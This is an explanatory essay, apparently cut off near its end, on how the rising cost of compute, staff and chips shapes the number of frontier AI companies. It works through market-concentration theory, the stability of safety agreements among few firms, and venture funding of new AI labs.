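# Capital intensity and the number of frontier AI competitors

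## What a frontier AI model costs and who is building one

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date, and "the frontier" also refers to the companies able to build such systems. In late 2026, these companies include Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google, which makes Gemini. They spend billions of dollars a year on specialised chips, data centers to house them, and staff. Observers disagree about how this expense affects the number of competitors. Some expect it to leave only a few firms, few enough to agree on safety practices such as testing before release. Others note that investors readily supply the money, and expect new companies to keep entering, which would make any agreement harder to reach. Still others think high costs won't exclude competitors for long, because latecomers can match the leaders' results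 at a fraction of the price.

All of them are arguing about two quantities, the cost of competing and the number of competitors, and both are slipperier than they look.

### What the money buys

Training sets a model's internal numbers by running enormous amounts of text, code and images through it on thousands of chips. Developers call the computing power this takes "compute". People who discuss a model's cost in public usually quote the cost of the final training run, which produces the released model, partly because outsiders can estimate that cost from the number of chips, the length of the run and the price of chip time.

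*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates training costs for 41 models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. For four of them, GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, it also estimates the cost of staff and experiments. Pay for researchers and engineers, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of the total, computing hardware 47% to 64%, and energy 2% to 6%. To account for experiments, failed attempts and later adjustments, the paper assumes that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run.

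That multiplier now looks low as a guide to what a company has to spend. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three developers' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. Final runs took 9.6% of the money at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to smaller trial runs, generating synthetic data, testing ideas, and models that were never released. OpenAI therefore spent about ten dollars on research compute for every dollar it spent on final runs.

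Cottier and colleagues estimated what went into one model, while Denain and Wu counted all the research compute a company bought in a period, including work that feeds later models or none at all. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the imbalance between the two is smaller in calculations performed than in dollars. The MiniMax figure relies on a rough guess about one video model, Hailuo 02, and falls to about 12% without the Hailuo family. The broader count is still the better measure of what it takes to compete, because a new company has to pay for its failed runs as well as the successful one, unless it can learn from another company's failures.

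Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has broken down total spending at three companies:

| Company and period | Research compute | Compute for serving users | Staff and other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4,100m (42%) | $2,700m (28%) | $2,900m (30%) | $9,700m |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142m (45%) | $38m (12%) | $134m (43%) | $314m |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183m (59%) | $9m (3%) | $120m (38%) | $312m |

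The Chinese figures come from stock exchange documents. The Anthropic row comes from press reports and was too low. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the company's draft prospectus put 2025 operating expenses at $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. None of these breakdowns lists data separately. Some of its cost is included in research compute, since companies now use models to write training material for other models, and licences and payments to human experts presumably fall under "other".

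### Amortised cost and cash outlay

The same training run can have two honest prices that differ by a factor of ten or more.

Suppose a company buys 10,000 chips at $40,000 each, including servers and networking, for a three-month training run. It spends $400 million before the run starts. When the run ends, the company still owns the chips, but they have lost some value because better ones have come onto the market. Cottier and colleagues' formula gives a loss of roughly 32% of the starting value for a full year of use, so three months cost about 8%, or $32 million. This is the amortised cost, the share of the hardware's value that the run used up. Renting the same chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $44 million.

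For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, Cottier and colleagues estimated an amortised cost of $40 million, including energy, and a hardware acquisition cost of $800 million. They recommend the amortised figure for judging whether a model pays for itself over time, and the acquisition figure for judging how high the barrier to entry is. People who call frontier models cheap tend to quote the amortised figure, while those who call them ruinous tend to quote the acquisition figure.

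### How fast the cost is rising

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of the largest final training runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. They projected a $1 billion run by the start of 2027. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated on November 5, gives a faster rate of 3.5 times a year. Compute for training frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 implies that costs grow about 3.4 times a year, which roughly agrees with the dashboard's rate. Over three years, costs would multiply by 14 at the 2.4 rate and by 43 at the 3.5 rate.

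The cost of the most expensive run of 2026 is much less certain. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the successive record holders for training cost in Epoch AI's database and finds a rise of about tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars amortised. That is only a doubling each year, slower than either trend, but developers disclose little about their largest runs, so the database may be missing the most expensive ones. Matsuoka's *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (2026) starts from a much higher figure, about $1.5 billion for a frontier-class run in 2026, and projects $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030. This projection is a scenario in which compute grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, half the rate Epoch AI has measured, while its unit cost falls by 25% a year, or by only 10% if the present shortage of memory chips lasts.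 Outsiders probably know the cost of the largest current run only to within a factor of four.

Company accounts give more reliable figures. On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). This figure includes serving customers as well as training, so it overstates the cost of research alone. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* records that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, more than in the entire first half, and $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI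 started with the larger budget, and Epoch AI reports that it committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, in an offering that raised $81.34 billion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) confirms the sum and the record. The largest initial share sale in history would thus pay for about two years of compute at the company's third-quarter rate, and for less if the rate keeps climbing. (The net loss of $104 billion that Xinhua reports for the first nine months of 2026 is no guide to the cost of building models. In the first half of the year $72.4 billion of the loss came from revaluing financing arrangements on paper.)

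### Fixed, marginal and sunk cost

Training a model is a fixed cost, which means the company spends the same amount whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. Each question the model answers then adds a further expense, called the marginal cost, which is mostly chip time and electricity.

Long contracts make more of the cost fixed. Anthropic rents much of its compute, but Almazora reports that it must pay for most of what it has committed to even if demand drops. The draft prospectus listed at least $518 billion of commitments over roughly a decade, about 80% of which Anthropic must pay however much computing power it uses. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote of one agreement worth at least $111.1 billion. It can cancel most of its agreement with Elon Musk's xAI at 90 days' notice. By the time of the public filing, the planned total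 had reached as much as $567 billion, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers have made no matching commitment and can leave at any time.

A sunk cost is spending that a company can't recover if it leaves the market. Fixed costs are often sunk, as with salaries, electricity and failed experiments, but a company that stops building models can recover some of the money it spent on chips by selling them or renting them out. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, and Matsuoka describes Meta setting up a similar business. This makes entry less risky than the upfront cost suggests, but only while other companies want the chips. If demand for AI fell, the chips'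 resale value would fall too, just when owners most wanted to sell.

Sunk costs also give an edge to whoever paid them first. Matsuoka models the cost of running AI systems on chips of different ages, measured per petabyte of data moved through the chips' memory. A company buying new chips in 2026 needs about 17.4 cents per petabyte to break even, because it has to recover their price. A company whose older chips have already paid for themselves needs only about 5.4 cents, to cover power and upkeep. It can therefore make a profit at a price that guarantees the newcomer a loss. In the model, the newcomer's break-even cost is 3.2 times the older owner's in 2026 and 1.9 times in 2027, when a better generation of chips arrives, and then the gap widens again. Different assumptions about hardware prices would change these ratios but not the mechanism behind them.

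For a firm entering a market, capital intensity is the amount of money it must commit before it can compete. An engineer could estimate that amount for a steel mill, but for AI it depends on what counts as competing.

### Three ways to count the competitors

The strictest count includes only companies that have recently had the best publicly available model. As of December 2026 there are three: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. SpaceX might be a fourth if the count covered a longer period or used different tests. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) names SpaceX's Grok alongside Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini as examples of the largest and most capable systems.

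The list of competitors is longer but much less certain if it includes companies within about six months of the best model. SpaceX probably qualifies, and so does Meta, although the evidence for Meta is weaker. The Chinese developers are almost exactly at the six-month cutoff. Most of them publish their models as "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of hacking ability, matched the scores that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

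The number of frontier companies also depends on the task used to compare them. Matsuoka judged an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, to match or beat the leading American products on long coding assignments. But in July, British and American government testers measured the hacking skills of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it well behind the leading American models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best closed models managed about 20 times. A company may therefore fall within the six-month limit on a coding test but outside it on a hacking test. The defensible answers lie between five, which counts only the American firms,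 and eleven, which adds all six companies that Epoch AI treats as China's leaders.

The loosest count includes every company with enough money to try building a frontier model. Among them are Amazon and Microsoft, which Anthropic's prospectus lists as competitors even though both are also its investors and suppliers. The count also includes Mistral AI in France and companies that raised large sums before they had anything to sell, such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. These bring the total to more than fifteen, and the count is not exhaustive. There is no agreed list, and one is hardly possible, because a company needs only an announcement and a round of funding to be counted.

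The cost of competing also depends on the definition. Staying among the three leaders now takes about $40 billion to $50 billion of compute a year. Z.ai, on the edge of the six-month circle, spent $216 million on research compute in the year to mid-2025, according to Denain and Wu, while OpenAI spent $5 billion in 2024. That is more than 20 times as much, though Z.ai's figure excludes some of its own hardware and its spending has surely risen since. Revenue is more concentrated than the number of competitors suggests, with the six Chinese leaders together earning about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

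The right count of frontier companies depends on what an agreement among them is meant to do. Three companies, perhaps four, would have to sign an agreement to hold back the most capable model. Keeping a dangerous ability out of circulation would require every company within six months of the frontier to sign, since any of them could release that ability half a year later. Companies that have only money matter to either agreement to the extent that they turn it into capability.

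## The view that high costs will leave a few firms able to agree

A safety agreement among three or four AI companies will achieve little if there are soon ten. People who expect the number to stay small can argue that high costs will concentrate the industry, and that a few firms will be able to keep an agreement more easily than many. The economists and lawyers who predict concentration mostly see it as a threat, while the hope that it could make AI safer comes from people who study AI risk.

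### Why one company can be cheaper than two

Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can serve it more cheaply than two or more can. Costs in such a market are "subadditive". If C(q) is the cost of supplying a quantity q, then for any way of dividing the output between two firms,

C(q1 + q2) < C(q1) + C(q2).

Suppose a company has to spend $10 billion a year developing its model, and computing costs another $20 a year per user. Serving 500 million users then costs $20 billion, or $40 per user. If two companies each develop a model and serve 250 million users, each spends $15 billion, and the cost per user rises to $60. The extra $10 billion pays for developing a second model, which doesn't benefit customers if the two models are equally good at the same things.

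Each company can then gain by undercutting the other, until the price falls to the $20 it costs to serve a user. At that price neither recovers any of its $10 billion, and eventually one gives up or sells itself to the other.

This example assumes that each extra user always costs $20. If the first company ran short of chips and had to pay more for every additional user, a second company might be cheaper. The example also assumes that customers don't care which model they use. In a RAND study, *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk (2024) include interchangeable products among their criteria for a natural monopoly, along with economies of scale, economies of scope, sunk costs and network effects. They treat the computing needed to answer users as a less significant cost than the fixed costs of development. That was more accurate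 in 2024 than it is now, since Epoch AI estimates that serving users took 28% of Anthropic's spending in 2025. The more a company spends on serving users, the smaller the share of total cost that a second firm duplicates.

Some evidence suggests that the leading models are close substitutes. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, used a public leaderboard that ranks models by which of two answers people prefer. In November 2024, the scores implied that OpenAI's top-ranked model would beat the fourth-ranked model, from Anthropic, only 57.7% of the time. They also cited observers who thought that the leading companies' prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Such prices are roughly what the two-company example predicts before one company leaves the market.

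### What keeps newcomers out

Economies of scale alone don't protect existing companies, because a newcomer could replace one of them. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, an earlier version of the same work, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue that several other barriers favour the incumbents. Foundation models are large models that developers can adapt to many uses.

Economies of scope are one barrier. The same model can plan a holiday or find errors in code, so a company can pay for it once and sell it in many markets. A newcomer competing in only one of those markets still needs a good model but has less revenue to pay for it.

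Newcomers also face a shortage of people who know how to build frontier models. Many of these people already work for the leaders, and a newcomer has to pay them a premium to move. Korinek and Vipra add that researchers like to work with talented colleagues and where they can use the most computing power. A company with plenty of chips therefore finds it easier to hire people, who then find ways to get more out of the chips.

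Data is a weaker barrier than it first appears. Companies can use conversations with customers to improve their models, which could bring in more customers and then more data. But Vipra and Korinek thought this effect minor compared with economies of scale, and in the later paper they said user data was not the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour the company that is behind if each additional piece of data adds much less than the last. The better argument for data as a barrier is that websites whose text was once free have begun to restrict access or charge for it, as Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) point out in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. The early developers collected much of their material before this happened.

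The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman put more weight on the industries that supply AI developers. Estimates from 2023 put Nvidia's share of the market for AI graphics chips between 80% and 95%. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures those chips, and only one company, ASML, sells the machines needed to make the smallest ones. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the market for rented computing power. Customers who leave one of them may have to rewrite their software and pay a fee to take their data with them, and some businesses have said they wouldn't switch even for a 20% discount.

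The cloud companies also have close ties to the AI developers. When Vipra and Korinek wrote, Microsoft's investment in OpenAI had made it OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and Google was Anthropic's preferred provider. In a shortage, contracts like these help a developer get chips that a newcomer has to wait for. They also show how a young company with a rich partner can enter the market, so the cloud companies control how high this barrier is. Narechania and Sitaraman conclude that the number of foundation models that can exist for any one kind of use "may be quite limited", and add that efficiency might even favour a small number.

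Vipra and Korinek predicted a few leaders with intense competition behind them, which is close to how the industry looks in late 2026. It looked less concentrated in between. GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model when they first circulated their paper in September 2023, but by November 2024, 16 developers had produced a model better than the original GPT-4. Korinek and Vipra compare this period to the early years of online platforms, when many companies lost money hoping to be the one that survived. They suggest that the shake-out may have begun in 2024, when Microsoft paid $650 million for a licence from the start-up Inflection AI and hired most of its staff. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.AI.

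They also describe how the leader could pull further ahead. AI now does some of the work of building AI, so the company with the best internal model may make the fastest progress on the next one. If the research doesn't get harder too quickly, the gap could keep growing until nobody else can compete. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, expect the opposite because they think latecomers can match the leaders cheaply within months. But they agree that only a few companies operate at the frontier.

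### Why a larger market may not hold more firms

But the market is growing too. If AI ends up doing a large part of the world's work, even a $100 billion development budget might be small compared with the revenue, leaving room for many companies. Rising costs reduce the number of firms that a market of a given size can support, while growth in the market increases it. Korinek and Vipra leave open whether costs or the market will grow faster.

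The economist John Sutton gave a reason to expect the two to rise together in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). His argument is easiest to see by starting with an industry in which every firm pays the same fixed cost F to enter. Suppose customers spend a total of S each year, and n identical firms compete by choosing how much to supply. In the standard model of this situation, each firm sells S/n and keeps a fraction 1/n of its sales after paying its running costs. It therefore earns S/n² towards its fixed cost. New firms enter until S/n² = F, which gives

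n = √(S/F).

A market that is 100 times larger holds ten times as many firms.

Sutton's theory covers industries where firms can spend more up front to make their product more attractive. A better product wins customers from every rival, and those customers are worth more in a larger market, so firms try to outspend each other as the market grows. Sutton called this spending an "endogenous" sunk cost because competition determines its size.

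In a simple version of the model, a product of quality u costs u^β to develop, where β measures how steeply the cost rises. Raising quality by 1% then costs β% of F. If all the firms start with equal quality, the improvement brings in extra profit equal to 2(n−1)²/n³ percent of S. Each firm keeps spending until the two are equal:

βF = 2S(n−1)²/n³.

A firm can stay in business only if its development cost is no more than it earns, so F can't exceed S/n². Putting these together gives

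(n−1)²/n ≤ β/2.

The maximum number of firms does not depend on the size of the market. If β is 3, so that doubling quality costs eight times as much, the market can support at most three firms, whether it is worth billions or trillions.

| Yearly sales in the market | Firms, if entry always costs $10bn | Firms, if spending buys quality (β = 3) | Development spending by each of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
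| $90bn | 3 | 3 | $9bn |
| $360bn | 6 | 3 | $36bn |
| $9,000bn | 30 | 3 | $889bn |

The result is sensitive to β. If doubling quality costs about 2,000 times as much (β = 11), there is room for seven firms. Goldstein and Salib note that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power, which suggests a high β. But quality in Sutton's model means whatever customers will pay for, and a modest gain on a test could be worth a great deal to a customer if it lets the model finish a job instead of almost finishing it. The theory therefore supports the prediction that there will be few firms more strongly than the prediction that there will be three.

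Sutton tested it on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. In industries that did little advertising, such as salt and sugar, larger markets could hold more firms without any one dominating. In heavily advertised industries, such as breakfast cereals and soft drinks, the leading firms kept a substantial share however large the market became. Research spending doesn't always have the same effect as advertising. Sutton explained in a later book, *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), that an industry can do a lot of research and still have many firms if customers want very different products, because improving one product doesn't attract customers who want another. General-purpose AI seems to be the kind of industry where a few firms hold most of the market, since a better model tends to be better at many jobs at once.

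So far AI has behaved roughly as Sutton would expect. Korinek and Vipra's top four in November 2024 were OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, and all but xAI are still at the very front two years later. The leaders' spending on compute has kept rising steeply. But two years is a short test, and the theory describes a settled industry in which every remaining firm covers its costs, while AI developers are still spending money they hope to earn later.

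### Why a small group can keep an agreement

A small number of firms may be able to reach an agreement, but each may still profit from breaking it. Economists usually study this problem in agreements on prices, and the same reasoning applies, with some changes, to agreements on safety.

Suppose n equal firms sell the same product and agree on a high price. Together they make a profit of M in each period, so each gets M/n. A firm that breaks the agreement can charge slightly less and take every customer, earning all of M once. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again. Whether breaking the agreement pays depends on how much a firm cares about the future. Call the present value of a dollar of profit in the next period δ, the discount factor. Keeping the agreement is worth

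M/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (M/n)/(1 − δ),

while breaking it is worth M. Keeping it is at least as good when

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

For an agreement to hold, the discount factor has to be at least 0.67 with three firms and at least 0.86 with seven. The minimum is higher with seven because each firm gives up a smaller share of future profits when it cheats but still gains the whole market today.

If interest were the only reason to discount the future, this difference would hardly matter. The condition would then require an interest rate per period of no more than 1/(n−1), which is 50% for three firms and about 17% for seven. Ordinary six-month interest rates are well below both. The number of firms becomes important when there is a real chance that the game will end, perhaps because one company gets too far ahead for the others to punish it. With interest of 5% per half-year, three firms can keep the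 agreement as long as each puts the chance of such an ending below 30% in any half-year. For seven firms, the limit is 10%. People who expect AI to transform the world within a few years should expect seven firms to find the condition hard to meet, and they may not be confident that three could meet it.

Assuming equal firms also makes the agreement look more stable than it would be. A firm with a share s of the profits will keep its promise only if its discount factor δ is at least 1 − s, so the smallest member has the strongest reason to cheat. A company with a 2% share needs a discount factor of 0.98, but interest of 5% per period alone limits it to about 0.95. This makes an agreement harder to sustain if it has to include the smaller Chinese developers as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. The calculation overstates the temptation, since a small company wouldn't have enough chips to serve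 everyone else's customers immediately, but it would still have less to lose than the leaders.

An agreement also depends on firms detecting breaches. If a breach goes unnoticed for k periods, the cheater captures the whole market for that time, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. If detection takes two periods instead of one, the required discount factor rises from 0.67 to 0.82 for three firms, and from 0.86 to 0.93 for seven. Prices are easy to check, but it is much harder for outsiders to find out whether a company tested its model properly or stopped when the results became inconvenient.

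More members make this checking harder. Three companies that inspect one another form three pairs, while seven form 21. If each company has a 5% chance of breaking the rules in a given year, by accident or on purpose, the chance that at least one does is 14% with three companies and 30% with seven. A larger group will spend more of its time deciding whether a breach was serious and who was responsible.

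Punishment also becomes less appealing as the number of firms grows. Suppose a company cuts a corner and gains six percentage points of market share. In a group of three, its two rivals lose three points each, which they will probably notice and resent. In a group of seven, each rival loses one point and may prefer to let another firm retaliate.

Punishing a company that breaks a safety agreement can itself be dangerous. When a price agreement breaks down, customers get lower prices. But if companies have agreed to test their models for three months before release, the obvious way to punish a company that skips the tests is to skip them too, which creates the danger the agreement was supposed to prevent. Milder punishments, such as excluding the offender from shared safety research, cause less harm but may not be enough to deter anyone. The condition shows only when an agreement could last,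 not that companies would make one, since a price war or a race is also a stable outcome of the same game.

People who work on AI governance have given more practical reasons for preferring a small number of developers. Vipra and Korinek, who were both affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI, report that safety researchers argue "a small number of foundation model developers are easier to monitor". This applies to monitoring by governments as much as by rival companies, because an inspector can get to know three laboratories better than eleven.

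They also describe a scenario in which competitors neglect safety research and rush out dangerous capabilities to stay ahead. In that case, they write, "monopolization through a responsible AGI developer is preferable to breakneck competition", because society would have more time to understand and regulate the technology. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any cognitive task a person can.) They add that a company in a concentrated market may take more account of the risks it creates. If a serious accident damaged the whole industry, for example, a company with a third of the business would bear a third of the loss, while one of seven equal companies would bear only a seventh. Either would still ignore most of the harm to people outside the industry.

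Leading AI developers made an early attempt at coordination in July 2023, when they made voluntary commitments at the White House, including a promise to work together on safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft then set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for research and shared good practice. The forum shows that a few companies can start talking quickly. It is weak evidence that they would keep a costly promise, such as holding back a profitable model, because talking costs them much less.

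### What else the firms might agree on

The conditions that help a small group of companies keep a safety agreement also help it keep prices high. Vipra and Korinek mention release dates and safety evaluations as other possible subjects of collusion. Companies that evaluate one another's models might agree to be lenient, for instance, and approve the dangerous models they were supposed to catch. In 2023 they couldn't tell whether the Frontier Model Forum would lean towards cooperation or collusion. Even now, an outsider would often have trouble telling the two apart, because a joint decision to delay a product can protect both the public and the companies' profits.

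Higher prices may be the least serious harm from having only a few AI companies. If thousands of businesses use one company's model, that company could cut off a competitor's access, and an error in the model could spread through all of them. Narechania and Sitaraman worry that a handful of AI companies would gain outsized political influence from their wealth and their control over information. Korinek and Vipra think that if someone builds AGI, market concentration could lead to an "unprecedented accumulation of power". Someone who wants few firms for the sake of safety has to weigh the risk of an AI accident against the risk of giving those firms this much power, and the firms' promises to behave responsibly aren't enough to settle that question.

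Concentration could even make accidents more likely. Vipra and Korinek point out that a few firms with large profits can afford to build more powerful models sooner than many firms with small profits. Those few firms could also spend their profits lobbying for weak rules, or for rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Vipra and Korinek therefore don't want to rely on the companies' restraint, and recommend that governments keep the market open to newcomers and hold the most capable models to safety standards, much as they regulate electricity companies.

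The two steps of the argument are also in tension, because an agreement that softens price competition makes room for more firms. Sutton found that tough price competition helps keep the number of firms small by leaving too little profit for others to survive. In a $90 billion market where entry costs $10 billion, three competing firms keep a third of their sales after running costs. That gives them $30 billion in total, just enough to cover their three entry costs. If they agreed to raise prices until they kept 80% of the same sales, they would have $72 billion, enough to support seven firms. The agreement would then need a discount factor of 0.86 instead of 0.67.

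A safety agreement would give newcomers an opening even if it didn't raise prices. If the leaders withheld a capability that customers wanted, a company outside the agreement could profit by selling it. The leaders could keep withholding it and remain few only if such a company had trouble raising the money to build a rival model.

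## The view that abundant capital keeps adding competitors

So far, that money has been easy to raise. Since 2024, investors have put $94.3 billion into 119 "neolabs", young companies that do research first and look for a product later. The count comes from a report by the venture capital firm Leonis Capital, translated into Chinese in 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). Only 16 of the 119 have disclosed any revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion between OpenAI's founding in 2015 and the release of ChatGPT seven years later. Radical Ventures, which invests in many neolabs, estimates in *The Rise of the NeoLab* that neolabs raised about seven times that amount in a single year. A cost of billions won't keep a new team out if investors will provide the money before it has anything to sell.

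These totals overstate how many companies are heading for the frontier. Leonis includes labs that work on robots and drug discovery, and Radical Ventures puts funding for neolabs pursuing general intelligence at only $15 billion. Leonis's total averages about $790 million per lab, less than 2% of what each of the three leaders now needs for a year of compute. Investors are mostly funding the labs' early work, so the view that capital is abundant depends on their investing again, and much more, when a lab looks promising. They did so for Anthropic, which held its record share sale only five years after its founding in 2021.

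### The arithmetic of a long shot

A company with no product can be a sensible investment if it has a small chance of becoming enormous. Suppose a new lab has a 1% chance of being worth $5 trillion and will otherwise be worth nothing. Its expected value is $50 billion. Etzioni's *The Virgin Unicorns* lists twelve AI labs with little or no product, all valued below $50 billion at their latest confirmed funding rounds. The highest valuation was $38 billion, and nine were valued at $8 billion or less.

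The $50 billion is too generous, because the investor has to wait for the money and share it with later investors. If p is the chance of success, V the value of a successful company, s the fraction of today's stake that survives later share sales, r the yearly return the investor requires and t the number of years, the company is worth

p × V × s / (1 + r)ᵗ

today. With a required return of 15%, a wait of seven years and later rounds that halve the stake, $50 billion shrinks to $9.4 billion. Seven years may be optimistic. Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues (2026), in *The Neolab Wild West*, write that investors in neolabs must be willing to wait five to seven years for a first commercial signal. But even $9.4 billion exceeds nine of Etzioni's twelve valuations.

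The answer is very sensitive to the two guesses. In each cell below, the first figure is the simple expected value and the second allows for waiting and later share sales.

| Chance of success | Success worth $500bn | Success worth $1tn | Success worth $5tn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.5bn → $0.09bn | $1bn → $0.19bn | $5bn → $0.9bn |
| 1% | $5bn → $0.9bn | $10bn → $1.9bn | $50bn → $9.4bn |
| 5% | $25bn → $4.7bn | $50bn → $9.4bn | $250bn → $47bn |

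Buying into a lab at a $5 billion valuation is a bargain if the lab has a 1% chance of reaching $5 trillion, but the price is more than five times too high if the chance is 0.1%. Too few labs have reached the frontier for anyone to tell those two probabilities apart.

Howard Marks, who co-founded the investment firm Oaktree, calls this "lottery-ticket thinking". In *Is It a Bubble?*, Marks (2025) uses the example of Etched, a start-up that raised $120 million to design AI chips. If that money had bought the whole company, a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion valuation would have given an expected return of more than eight times the investment. Marks accepts the method, which good venture capitalists use every day, but objects that the thought of a trillion dollars stops people from asking whether the inputs are reasonable.

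The assumed odds can be checked by adding them up across labs. If each of Leonis's 119 labs had a 1% chance of reaching $5 trillion, they should produce 1.2 such companies on average, which is ambitious but conceivable. At 5% each, they should produce six, worth $30 trillion together. Each lab's odds should also fall as the number of labs grows, because they compete for the same researchers, chips and customers. An investor who looks at one lab at a time can easily miss this, so the long-shot calculation justifies a few such investments much better than a hundred.

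### Why investors accept the odds

Spreading the money over several labs can still leave a fund with a high chance of missing a very large success. Suppose a fund invests $100 million in each of ten labs at valuations of $5 billion, and later rounds dilute its 2% stakes to 1%. If one lab reached a valuation of $5 trillion, the fund's stake in it would be worth $50 billion, or 50 times the whole fund. But if each lab has an independent 1% chance of reaching that valuation, there is about a 90% chance that none of them will.

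Venture capitalists accept odds like these because a few huge successes bring in most of the industry's profits. In July 2026, Rothschild & Co reported on research in which 5% of venture capitalists earned about 90% of those profits. A firm that misses the winner therefore loses more than one that backs several failures. Marks quotes a colleague, Bob O'Leary, who recommends owning shares in enough AI companies to include the eventual winner. O'Leary adds that this fails if the winner isn't yet among the candidates, as happened when Google overtook Lycos in search and Facebook overtook MySpace. Investors who share that concern have a reason to fund the next entrant too.

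With no revenue to examine, investors look at the founders. Etzioni traces the founders of nearly all twelve labs to four institutions: DeepMind, OpenAI, Berkeley and Stanford. Reputation is a reasonable guide where experience is scarce, and Leonis guesses that only a few thousand people could credibly lead a training run near the frontier. A high valuation also helps a lab hire such people, because the lab can offer valuable shares to researchers whose employers would pay tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to keep them. But this reasoning can become circular. Leonis found that investors treat enthusiasm for one round as evidence for a higher price in the next. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, raised $2 billion for her company, Thinking Machines Lab, even though she would answer no questions in a pitch that promised the best AI people, according to an investor's account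 that Marks retells.

If the research fails, a larger company may still want the team. Likomanova reports in *The Rise of Neolabs and The Talent Squeeze* that a growing number of investors regard elite researchers as an asset that keeps its value even if the company never sells much. Venture investors also usually hold preferred shares, which repay them before founders and staff. Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion when it was valued at $32 billion. On the usual terms, a sale for $3.2 billion, a tenth of that valuation, would return all the investors' money.

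Radical Ventures is less confident about this fallback. Buyers sometimes hire a lab's staff without buying the company, which can leave investors with little, and most large cloud companies already have a partner. Staff can also leave before any sale. Стаценко (2026) reports in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that a third of the Thinking Machines team had left by November 2026, some of them for Meta. The company was nevertheless preparing to raise $5 billion at a valuation of up to $40 billion.

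Investors can also limit their losses by paying in stages. Suppose a lab needs $1 billion now and $20 billion later, and only one lab in twenty makes enough progress to justify the second payment. Investors then expect to spend an average of $2 billion per lab instead of $21 billion. Drug companies raise money this way, after each set of trial results. Etzioni objects that AI labs tend to receive one large sum based on a CV. Labs do raise further rounds, but they have no equivalent of a clinical trial to show whether the research is working.

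Later payments also reduce early investors' gains, so capital intensity still deters some investors. Leonis considers a lab with a $32 billion valuation that must raise another $15 billion before it has a business. If it eventually reaches $100 billion, today's investors make only about 2.5 times their money, and a tenfold return would require a value of nearly $400 billion. Investors in a $1 billion lab that needs only another $300 million would make about 87 times their money if it reached the same $100 billion. High costs push return-seeking investors towards cheaper projects, although some of the largest backers have other reasons to invest.

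### Founding by departure

Investors need founders to fund, and the leading labs train the most plausible candidates. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolab founders from DeepMind alone. These people know which methods work and, perhaps more usefully, which ones failed. They keep that knowledge when they leave, even if a contract forbids them from taking documents. Since most research compute goes into experiments rather than final training runs, a researcher who remembers the results can save a new company a great deal of money.

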